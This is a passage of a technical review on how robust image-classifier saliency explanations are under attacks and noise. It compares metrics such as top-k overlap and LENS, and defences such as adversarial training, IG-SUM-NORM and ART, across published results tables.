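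Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility of an explanation can be largely separate from the fragility of the prediction. If so, an attacker still has many changes to try under the condition that the prediction stays the same. But this condition may make the test harder for some defended models, because an attacker can use the whole budget against a network with stable predictions, whereas many changes are ruled out if the predictions flip easily.

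A network's output can change even when the predicted class doesn't, since the probability of "dog" could fall from 99% to 51% without a change of label. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the output instead of forbidding a change of class. Their attacker maximises the angle-based score minus γ‖l − l′‖, where l and l′ are the log-probabilities of the classes before and after the change and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also discourages small shifts in confidence, but the attacker can still change the class if doing so changes the explanation enough.

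Some scores with "robustness" in their name don't measure the robustness of an explanation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes Robustness-Sᵣ, the smallest input change that makes the model misclassify the input. This score requires the prediction to change, so it isn't comparable with any of the metrics above.

Researchers also have to decide which inputs to attack. Chen, Wu and colleagues score only the test images that the model classifies correctly, because an explanation of a wrong answer is a poor reference point. But each model is then tested on a different set of images. Of the 136 images in the Flower test set, the undefended network classified 118 correctly and the IG-SUM-NORM network classified 112. A less accurate model may be left with the easier images. Using only the images that every model classifies correctly would avoid this problem.

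### Normalisation, k and the budget

If an attack doubles every score in the six-feature example, the Euclidean distance is 1.34, much larger than for version A or B. But the ranking is unchanged, and so is the heat map, because software normally rescales a map before displaying it. Mehrpanah and colleagues normalise for this reason, arguing that changes of direction correspond more closely to changes of meaning than changes of magnitude do. Normalising also prevents a defence from looking good just because it shrinks all the gradients.

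Measured robustness also depends on how negative values are handled. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, so a word with a score of −0.8 can come first, while a ranking by signed value would put it near the bottom. It also sets negative Spearman correlations to zero before averaging, which would raise the average for two texts with correlations of 0.8 and −0.4 from 0.2 to 0.4.

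The value of k means little without the total number of features. Kamath and colleagues use k = 100 for MNIST, which is 13% of the 784 pixels, and k = 1,000 for Flower, which is 6% of the 16,384 pixels. Their ImageNet images have 51,529 pixels, so the top 1,000 is only 2%. A larger share makes a high overlap easier to reach, since unrelated maps share more top features by chance. Reporting several thresholds makes the result depend less on one choice. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) gives overlaps for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, though it compares different models on the same input instead of one model on two inputs.

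A perturbation budget must specify how change is measured as well as how much is allowed. If each of n input values can change by up to ε, the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√n. For MNIST, √n is 28, so a limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a Euclidean length of 8.4. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 is far weaker, although a paper would write either budget as ε = 0.3. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is 388. √n also appears in one of the bounds that Wang and Kong prove for attacks with a per-pixel limit, and they warn that it can make the bound too loose to be meaningful for large inputs.

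### Worst-case and random changes

A worst-case test searches for the input change that alters the explanation most, while a random test adds noise to the input and measures how much the explanation changes. Random tests take less computation and need no gradients, so they work with any explanation method. A common one is Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019. It estimates the largest change in the explanation from a sample of noisy copies of the input.

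The method for estimating maximum sensitivity varies from paper to paper. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 copies with a radius of 0.1, scales each map to length 1, and records the largest change in any single score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also uses 50 copies, but with a radius of 0.2, and divides the length of the whole change by the length of the original map. Values from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

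Testing an explanation on 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image is unlikely to come close to the worst case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the explanation is sensitive to only one direction in that space, a random step typically moves about 1/55 of its length in that direction, because √3,072 is about 55. The best of 50 random steps usually moves about 1/22 of its length. Real networks are sensitive in more than one direction, so the gap between random and worst-case results is normally smaller, but random tests still tend to make explanations look more robust than they are under attack.

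Kamath and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Integrated Gradients. For the undefended Flower model, the average top-1,000 overlap was 17.9% under the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues and 82.1% under random noise. Adversarial training raised these figures to 59.4% and 90.3%, gains of 41.5 and 8.3 points. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the overlap by 7.4 points under attack but lowered it by 5.2 points under random noise.

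The right test depends on whether the concern is accidental noise or someone who wants to mislead. A search for damaging changes gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better attack might find a more damaging one.

The search also depends on which output the explanation refers to. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the class probability, which is curved even in a ReLU network, so they can attack the network itself instead of a softplus copy.

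Even a careful worst-case score can mislead on its own. In the same experiments, a ResNet-50 whose ReLU units had been replaced after training got a perfect score of 0.00, but its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

### Shifts to a neighbouring pixel

If the most important pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right, the map looks the same to a viewer, but the top-k overlap is zero. Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap therefore makes attributions seem more fragile than they are, and can make random noise look like a strong attack.

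The locality-aware metrics called LENS count a pixel as preserved if it has a counterpart nearby. Each top pixel has a square window around it that extends w pixels in every direction, so the window is 3 pixels wide for w = 1 and 7 for w = 3. LENS-precision is the share of the original top-k pixels that fall inside a window around one of the new top-k pixels. LENS-recall is the share of the new top-k pixels that fall inside a window around one of the original ones. With w = 0, both equal the ordinary top-k overlap. LENS also includes a version of Kendall's correlation that first replaces each score with the average over its window.

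For the undefended MNIST model under attack, the top-100 overlap was 46.4%, while LENS-precision with w = 1 was 94.3%, so the new top pixels still covered most of the original area. However, LENS-recall was only 62.1%. The attack therefore did more than shift the map slightly, since 38% of the new top pixels were not next to any original one.

The metrics also changed the apparent value of adversarial training, as these results for Integrated Gradients show:

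| Test | Metric | Undefended | Adversarial training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | Top-k overlap | 38.4% | 74.4% | +36.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | LENS-recall, w = 1 | 91.2% | 95.7% | +4.5 |
| ImageNet, random noise | Top-k overlap | 26.4% | 19.5% | −6.9 |
| ImageNet, random noise | LENS-recall, w = 3 | 71.5% | 73.4% | +1.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain disappears because the undefended model already scores above 90%. On ImageNet, a loss becomes a small gain. IG-SUM-NORM trails adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST by top-k overlap (69.5% to 74.4%) but effectively ties with it by LENS-recall (96.1% to 95.7%).

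The choice of metric isn't the only source of such differences. Chen, Wu and colleagues had measured a top-k overlap of just 46.1% for adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST. Kamath and colleagues say they reused the same architecture and attack settings, yet their result differs by 28 points.

LENS scores are never lower than the top-k overlap, and if the windows cover most of the image, even an unrelated map will score well. The 3 × 3 windows around 100 pixels contain up to 900 positions, more than an MNIST image has. On ImageNet, 7 × 7 windows around 1,000 pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 51,529 pixels.

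This problem is worse for another proposal in the same paper, which spreads out the top pixels to represent several important parts of an image instead of one bright patch. It repeatedly picks the highest-scoring pixel that remains and excludes its neighbours, until it has k pixels. With this selection, LENS-recall for an undefended SqueezeNet on ImageNet under attack rose from 28.2% to 73.0%. But spread-out windows overlap less and so cover more of the image, and the paper doesn't report what an unrelated map would score.

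It is also unclear how well LENS scores hold up against attacks designed to lower them. Kamath and colleagues modified the existing attack to lower LENS-precision directly, but the modified attack was weaker than the original, even when measured by LENS-precision. They conclude that attacking these metrics may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a stronger attack, high LENS scores could partly reflect the weakness of the attacks used to test them.

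As further support, the paper cites a survey in which people compared pairs of maps for Flower images. In the main result, 70% of the answers agreed with LENS rather than top-k overlap. The paper doesn't state the number of participants, but the figures for the two attacked images, 70.37% and 81.48%, match 19 and 22 answers out of 27. The answers counted in favour of LENS also include those from people who said that both maps explained the image well but were dissimilar, and from people who preferred the attacked map. Those answers suggest that an altered map can still be convincing, but they don't show that the map hasn't changed.

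## What do defences gain on images, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Later papers on image defences keep comparing their results with an experiment that Chen, Wu and colleagues published in 2019. It covered four image collections. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. Flower contains only 1,360 photographs of 17 common British flowers, at 128 × 128 pixels. The researchers trained four networks on each collection, one without a defence, one with ordinary adversarial training, one with IG-NORM and one with IG-SUM-NORM.

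The network for greyscale images was small, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. The one for colour photographs was a small residual network, a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. The researchers attacked Integrated Gradients with the top-k search by Ghorbani and colleagues, using 50 steps on GTSRB and 100 elsewhere. Results varied between runs on graphics processors, so the researchers attacked every image three times and kept the attempt with the lowest Kendall's correlation.

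The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and about 3% on the colour photographs, so the gains on different collections were measured against attacks of very different strength. The defended networks had also trained on changes of the same size as the test allowed, so the results don't show how well they would resist larger ones.

Top-k overlap uses k = 1,000 on Flower and k = 100 elsewhere, although the MNIST attack targeted the top 200 pixels. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a separate attack on the prediction.

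| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.176 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.242 |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Undefended | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
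| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial training | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% | 0.617 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | Undefended | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% | 0.679 |
| GTSRB | Adversarial training | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% | 0.752 |
| GTSRB | IG-NORM | 97.02% | 75.24% | 74.81% | 0.756 |
| GTSRB | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% | 0.768 |
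| Flower | Undefended | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
| Flower | Adversarial training | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

IG-SUM-NORM raised top-k overlap by 25.8 points on MNIST, 33.1 on Fashion-MNIST, 19.9 on GTSRB and 58.2 on Flower. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8, 5.4, 2.9 and 4.4 points respectively. The Flower gain is the largest partly because the undefended network's overlap was only 8.1%, close to the 6% or so of their top 1,000 pixels that two unrelated maps would share by chance.

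The accuracy figures for Flower are rough, since a loss of 4.4 points on its 136 test images means only six fewer classified correctly. The loss was two images with IG-NORM and four with adversarial training. Differences this small could easily come from the random split into training and test images.

### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training?

Compared with an undefended network, IG-SUM-NORM looks very effective. But adversarial training, which has no term for explanations, had already produced much of the same gain:

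| Dataset | Accuracy lost: adversarial training | Accuracy lost: IG-SUM-NORM | Overlap gained: adversarial training | Overlap gained: IG-SUM-NORM | Adversarial training's share of the overlap gain | The same share by Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 62% | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 33.1 | 21% | 77% |
| GTSRB | 1.0 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 19.9 | 74% | 82% |
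| Flower | 2.9 | 4.4 | 47.8 | 58.2 | 82% | 94% |

The only low share, 21% on Fashion-MNIST, is hard to trust. It rises to 77% when measured by Kendall's correlation instead. When Kamath and colleagues ran the same comparison for their 2024 paper, adversarial training kept more of the top pixels than IG-SUM-NORM did, so it would account for the whole gain.

A specialised defence should therefore be judged by how much it improves on adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM gave 9.9 and 26.0 points more overlap than adversarial training, with accuracy at most 0.3 points lower. On GTSRB, it gave only 5.2 points more overlap, with accuracy 1.9 points lower. It also protected predictions less well than adversarial training on every dataset except Flower. Anyone who already uses adversarial training to protect predictions also gets much of the explanation robustness, and may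 not find the rest worth a slower and less stable training method.

### Improved penalties on the same networks

Sarkar and colleagues tested their two penalties in 2020 on the same four collections, with the same small networks and the same kind of attack. They improved on IG-SUM-NORM everywhere:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Change from IG-SUM-NORM | Top-k overlap | Change from IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
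| MNIST | 98.41% | +0.1 | 81.00% | +8.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.45% | 0.0 | 81.50% | +9.4 |
| GTSRB | 97.57% | +1.9 | 77.15% | +3.1 |
| Flower | 83.09% | +0.7 | 69.50% | +3.2 |

On GTSRB, this defence almost matches the clean accuracy of adversarial training and keeps 8.3 percentage points more of the top pixels, a better trade-off than IG-SUM-NORM's. Its extra accuracy on Flower amounts to one more correctly classified image. Sarkar and colleagues report that it takes at most 20–25% longer to train than IG-SUM-NORM.

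However, Sarkar and colleagues describe the scores as medians and Chen, Wu and colleagues describe theirs as averages, even though the figures for the three older training methods match the 2019 table to the last digit. If the new scores are medians and the old ones are averages, part of the improvement could come from the change of statistic, because a few very low scores pull down an average but barely change a median.

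The two penalties also provide much of the same benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty that concentrates the correct class's map gave an overlap of 78.8% on its own, and the penalty weighted by each pixel's original score gave 79.1%. Using both gave 81.5%, compared with 72.1% for IG-SUM-NORM.

To check quality, the researchers compared each defended network's maps with those of an undefended network. On Flower, the Spearman correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for IG-SUM-NORM and 0.72 for adversarial training. The higher correlation shows that their training changes the maps less, but not that the maps are faithful. A defended network has different weights and may rely on different pixels, in which case a faithful map should look different too. The researchers also asked ten people to choose the map that best matched the object in the picture. Seven chose the map from the researchers'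 method on Flower, but four did on MNIST, where the other two methods got three votes each.

### Results on wider networks

Singh and colleagues tested ART on WideResNets, much larger convolutional networks with many more filters in each layer. They used a 28-layer version for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Flower, and a narrower 40-layer version for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attack again targeted Integrated Gradients and could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. Sarkar and colleagues later tested their own method on two of these datasets with the 28-layer network. They took the ART figures from the earlier paper because ART's code wasn't public.

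| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 95.26% | 0.00% | 40.25% | 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.32% | 44.07% | 69.00% | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | ART | 89.84% | 37.58% | 92.90% | 0.918 |
| SVHN | Undefended | 95.66% | 0.00% | 60.43% | 0.565 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 92.84% | 50.12% | 39.67% | 0.556 |
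| SVHN | ART | 95.47% | 43.56% | 61.37% | 0.726 |
| GTSRB | Undefended | 99.43% | 19.90% | 68.74% | 0.765 |
| GTSRB | Adversarial training | 98.36% | 87.49% | 86.13% | 0.884 |
| GTSRB | ART | 98.47% | 84.66% | 91.96% | 0.893 |
| GTSRB | Sarkar and colleagues | 98.41% | 85.17% | 92.14% | 0.950 |
| Flower | Undefended | 93.91% | 0.00% | 38.22% | 0.564 |
| Flower | Adversarial training | 92.64% | 69.85% | 80.84% | 0.841 |
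| Flower | ART | 93.21% | 33.08% | 79.84% | 0.849 |
| Flower | Sarkar and colleagues | 90.31% | 74.26% | 95.50% | 0.977 |

The case for a specialised defence is strongest on CIFAR-10, where ART gained 52.7 points of overlap and lost 5.4 points of accuracy, while adversarial training gained 28.8 and lost 7.9. But on Flower, adversarial training kept one point more of the top pixels than ART and more than twice as much accuracy under attack. Sarkar and colleagues reached 95.5% on Flower but lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy, while ART lost 0.7.

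The SVHN result doesn't fit the 2019 pattern. Adversarial training lowered top-k overlap by 20.8 points and left Kendall's correlation almost unchanged, while ART raised overlap by less than a point and the correlation by 0.16. Adversarial training evidently doesn't make explanations more robust on every dataset, even when it protects the predictions well.

Singh and colleagues also tested other attacks and explanation methods on CIFAR-10, and found that ART's benefit wasn't limited to the explanation method in their main test. Against the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which pushes the map towards a chosen target, ART kept 70.6% of the top pixels, compared with 31.8% for adversarial training. ART raised the overlap from 13.7% to 76.1% for the plain gradient. For GradSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, it raised the overlap from 4.5% to 48.3%.

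Each accuracy figure depends on the strength of the penalty used in training. The experiments with ART set this strength, λ, to 0.5. Raising it further made the explanations more robust until about 0.75, while clean accuracy fell. Comparing two defences at one setting each can miss this trade-off. A fair comparison would vary the strength of both and compare how robust their explanations are at the same accuracy.

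### Which image results can be compared?

The ART paper lists IG-SUM-NORM alongside its own results for GTSRB and Flower, but the IG-SUM-NORM figures come from the small residual networks of 2019. On Flower, ART's overlap of 79.8% is 13.5 points higher than IG-SUM-NORM's 66.3%. However, ART's undefended WideResNet started at 38.2% and IG-SUM-NORM's undefended small network at 8.1%, so ART gained 41.6 points and IG-SUM-NORM gained 58.2. Because the starting points differ, neither the final overlap nor the gain settles which defence is better.

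The training methods also differ in the kind of change they penalise. Wang and Kong note that Robust Attribution Regularization uses the sum of absolute changes, FAR uses Pearson's correlation, and an earlier method of their own uses cosine similarity because it is related to Kendall's correlation. ART also uses cosine similarity, but between the gradient and the image rather than between two attributions. A test that scores explanations by cosine similarity or Kendall's correlation could therefore favour a defence trained on cosine similarity. The results for such a defence would be more convincing if it also did well on top-k overlap.

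The 2020 tests of Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) are even harder to compare with the others. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and their "Flower" is a different dataset from the one in the 2019 experiment. The formula they print for top-k intersection adds up the altered map's scores on the original top pixels rather than counting how many of those pixels are still in the top k, so the figures may not be comparable with top-k overlap in the other papers.

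Their cosine distances (one minus cosine similarity) are easier to interpret. They attacked 500 images with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 per pixel, plotted the average distance against the logarithm of the limit, and reported the area under the curve. The curve is three units wide, so dividing an area by three gives the average distance, and lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient times input, top-k attack | Integrated Gradients, top-k attack | Gradient times input, targeted attack | Integrated Gradients, targeted attack |
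|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| SSR | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The results tables give accuracy only for the defended networks, so they don't show how much each defence reduced accuracy. SSR and adversarial training performed similarly overall. SSR was better for gradient times input, adversarial training was better for Integrated Gradients under the targeted attack, and they were almost equal in the remaining test. SSR's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than adversarial training's.

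Adversarial training may also have been at a disadvantage because it trained on changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an attack that can change each value by 8/255 can reach a length of about 1.7, roughly seven times that limit. Wang and colleagues observe that changing the settings of adversarial training affects its robustness, so training on larger changes might have reversed some of the close results.

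IG-NORM had by far the most stable explanations, but they are of little use when the network misclassifies half its images. In the 2019 experiment, it lost no more than 6 points of accuracy on any collection. Wang and colleagues found that training converged slowly and depended heavily on the initial weights, and they reported the best of several attempts. They also used the default settings from the published code, so more careful tuning might have preserved some of the accuracy. Even so, the small losses in the 2019 table do not guarantee small losses with another network or collection.

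### Do the gains carry over to larger images?

Most of these gains come from small images. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered top-k overlap under random noise. Even LENS-recall, which allows for small shifts, rose only slightly.

Dataset size may not explain the ImageNet result. On MNIST, adversarial training also lowered overlap under random noise but raised it under attack, so the ImageNet result may partly reflect the type of test. Adversarial training also lowered overlap on SVHN, even though those images are small. Still, the ImageNet figures show no sign of a benefit like the 48 points that adversarial training gained on Flower in 2019.

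Averaging over noisy copies of the image did better on ImageNet. It doesn't change the network, so clean accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked 1,000 images with the top-k search. The cosine-distance area fell from 0.93 for gradient times input to 0.49 with SmoothGrad and 0.41 with Uniform Gradient. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 0.70 to 0.62 with SmoothGrad and 0.67 with Uniform Gradient.

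Wang and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels may influence how well each method works. But they also used much more noise on ImageNet than on the smaller images. SmoothGrad's noise was twice as large relative to the brightness range. Uniform Gradient drew its copies from within 20% of the range on either side, compared with less than 2% (4 out of 255) on the smaller images. The stronger smoothing alone could explain the larger gain, and the paper doesn't separate the two causes in these results.

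### Adversarial training and saliency maps in 2026

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made saliency maps sharper and steadier under noise but worsened another measure of stability. They proposed a small addition to the network to correct this.

Their addition, feature-map smoothing, sits after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps:

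output = A + mix(blur(A))

Training then proceeds as in ordinary adversarial training. The block is meant to damp the fine, rapid variation inside the network that can make gradients change abruptly. But the original map A passes through unchanged, so later layers could still learn to use that variation.

The theoretical motivation is a limit on how much an explanation can change in a model with a single unit, H(w·x). For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the change is at most:

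(max|H′| ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

Here H′ is the slope of the unit's activation function and H″ is its curvature. The curvature term disappears in a linear model, but the slope term remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline. Lower curvature therefore can't make Integrated Gradients scores completely constant, although it can do so for the plain gradient.

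The experiment compared undefended, adversarially trained and smoothed adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. It used the small network LeNet for Fashion-MNIST, and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues measured explanations only on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly, so each network was scored on the same images.

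Sharpness here means the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total score. Output stability compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output, and lower is better. The explanation scores in the table are for the plain gradient.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
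| Fashion-MNIST | Undefended | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial training | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Undefended | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
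| ImageNette | Adversarial training | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Accuracy fell far more than in the earlier experiments. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 5.1 in 2019 under the same limit per pixel, although the networks differed. On CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 10.4 points, but training there allowed changes about three times as large as in the ART experiments.

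Adversarial training used the smallest perturbation budget on ImageNette, 1/255 per pixel, but reduced accuracy the most there, by 25.5 points. Smoothing reduced it by another 4.2 points. Accuracy under attack was only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, so adversarial training seems to have worked poorly on this collection. The ImageNette results are therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained robust network would behave.

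Smoothing improved output stability on Fashion-MNIST, restoring about two-thirds of the stability lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference for the plain gradient and reversed about half of a small deterioration for Integrated Gradients, from 4.48 to 4.36. Smoothing changed sharpness by at most 0.01.

The metric may account for part of this deterioration, because it divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the output. Suppose noise changes an undefended network's explanation by 0.4 and its output by 2, for a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training reduces the change in the explanation to 0.2 and the change in the output to 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.4, which is a worse score even though the explanation is more stable. Since adversarial training is meant to stabilise the output, a higher ratio doesn't by itself show that explanations have become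 more fragile.

Bhusal and colleagues also measured stability directly, by adding Gaussian noise to the images and comparing the maps for structural similarity. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and smoothing increased the similarity further. Because the noise is random, this test doesn't show whether smoothing helps against an attribution attack. In a separate study, 65 participants rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. Faithfulness needs its own test, so the researchers removed pixels and measured the effect on the prediction. They report no loss of faithfulness from smoothing.

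## Does the network architecture change the result?

Almost all the image results so far come from convolutional networks. How much a defence can help a vision transformer depends partly on how stable the transformer's explanations are without one. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured this stability in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

### Undefended networks under noise

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 explanation methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and the image-processing half of CLIP, another transformer, which was trained to match images with captions. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs, kept those that the network classified correctly, and measured how far a small change to the input could alter each explanation (Max-Sensitivity,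 where lower is better).

| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| IG-IDGI | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.467 | 0.494 |
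| Average of all 11 methods | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

IG-IDGI is a version of Integrated Gradients that discards part of each gradient as noise. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the network's confidence drops.

No architecture was the most stable for every method. Seven of the 11 methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, were more stable on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50. But ViT-Base had the worst average because a few methods were much less stable on it. IG-IDGI, for example, was more than five times as sensitive on ViT-Base as on ResNet-50.

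Occlusion's perfect score on ResNet-50 looks more like a fault in the calculation than a property of the network. The reported spread is zero, which would mean that not one map changed measurably. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the score to Occlusion's fixed sliding window, but a fixed procedure can still produce different maps for different inputs, and the same window gave 0.467 and 0.494 on the transformers.

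SmoothGrad's scores are also surprising, since averaging over noisy copies made explanations more stable in the experiments by Yeh and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. SmoothGrad draws new noise each time, so even two maps of the same image differ slightly. This can't fully account for its scores, because Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad also draws new noise and was among the most stable methods.

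The architecture can also change what a method computes. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the plain gradient that blocks negative signals at each ReLU. On both transformers, it matched the plain gradient to three decimal places on every ImageNet measure except infidelity and sensitivity, where the two were very close. This is probably because these transformers contain no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient.

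The benchmark's main conclusion is that the best explanation method depends on the architecture. When results were averaged over six metrics and all datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and Occlusion on CLIP. But two of the six metrics, which should measure different aspects of localisation, have identical values in every row of the ImageNet results, so localisation effectively counts twice. The average ranks for ImageNet with ResNet-50 are also inconsistent. Grad-CAM has the best rank in the main table, 2.67, but 4.50 in the supplement, behind Guided Backpropagation at 3.83.

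Kowsar and colleagues also attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, saying that both use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. However, the ViT-Base model listed in their supplement uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the models also differ in patch size.

The type of image matters too. SmoothGrad did worse with the transformer than with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but better on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where its sensitivity was 0.017 with the transformer and 0.853 with ResNet-50. The medical networks came from different projects and had their own training, so architecture isn't the only possible cause.

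### Stability when the prediction survives

Kowsar and colleagues don't describe checking whether the predicted class stayed the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, make this check central to their benchmark, FASS. They alter an image and compare the explanations for the original and altered versions only if the predicted class stays the same. The retention rate is the share of image pairs that pass this check.

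Older benchmarks are less useful for this question. M4 compares explanation methods across models and data types, but it measures faithfulness, not robustness. LATEC measures robustness, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out that it uses small amounts of noise and doesn't require the prediction to stay the same.

FASS covers three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer, ViT-B/16. The explanation methods are Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME. FASS applies five changes to each image: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise and heavy JPEG compression. The changes do not include an attribution attack, and the networks have no defence.

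The FASS score is the average of three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

FASS = (S + (ρ + 1)/2 + J) / 3

S is structural similarity, which compares local patterns in the two maps. ρ is Spearman's correlation, rescaled so that unrelated rankings score 0.5. J is the Jaccard overlap of the two maps' top-100 feature sets, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

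The rescaling makes the rankings look more stable than they are. The paper lists a correlation of 0.603 for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet and calls it moderate. But the three listed measures average to the FASS score only if 0.603 is the rescaled value, so the actual correlation is 0.21. For LIME, the listed value is 0.582 and the actual correlation is 0.16. Grad-CAM's actual correlation is still high, at 0.93.

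Jaccard overlap is lower than the top-k overlap used elsewhere. If two top-100 sets share 50 features, top-k overlap is 50% but Jaccard overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Integrated Gradients' Jaccard overlap of 0.06 corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 11%.

### Retention and stability by architecture

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate results for each network and each kind of change. Only rotation and noise left a substantial share of the ImageNet predictions intact:

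| Network | Rotation: retention | Rotation: Integrated Gradients | Rotation: Grad-CAM | Noise: retention | Noise: Integrated Gradients | Noise: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 0.471 | 0.726 | 70.1% | 0.642 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.4% | 0.466 | 0.761 | 70.5% | 0.642 | 0.915 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 68.3% | 0.483 | 0.779 | 71.3% | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.7% | 0.497 | 0.762 | 73.0% | 0.768 | 0.822 |

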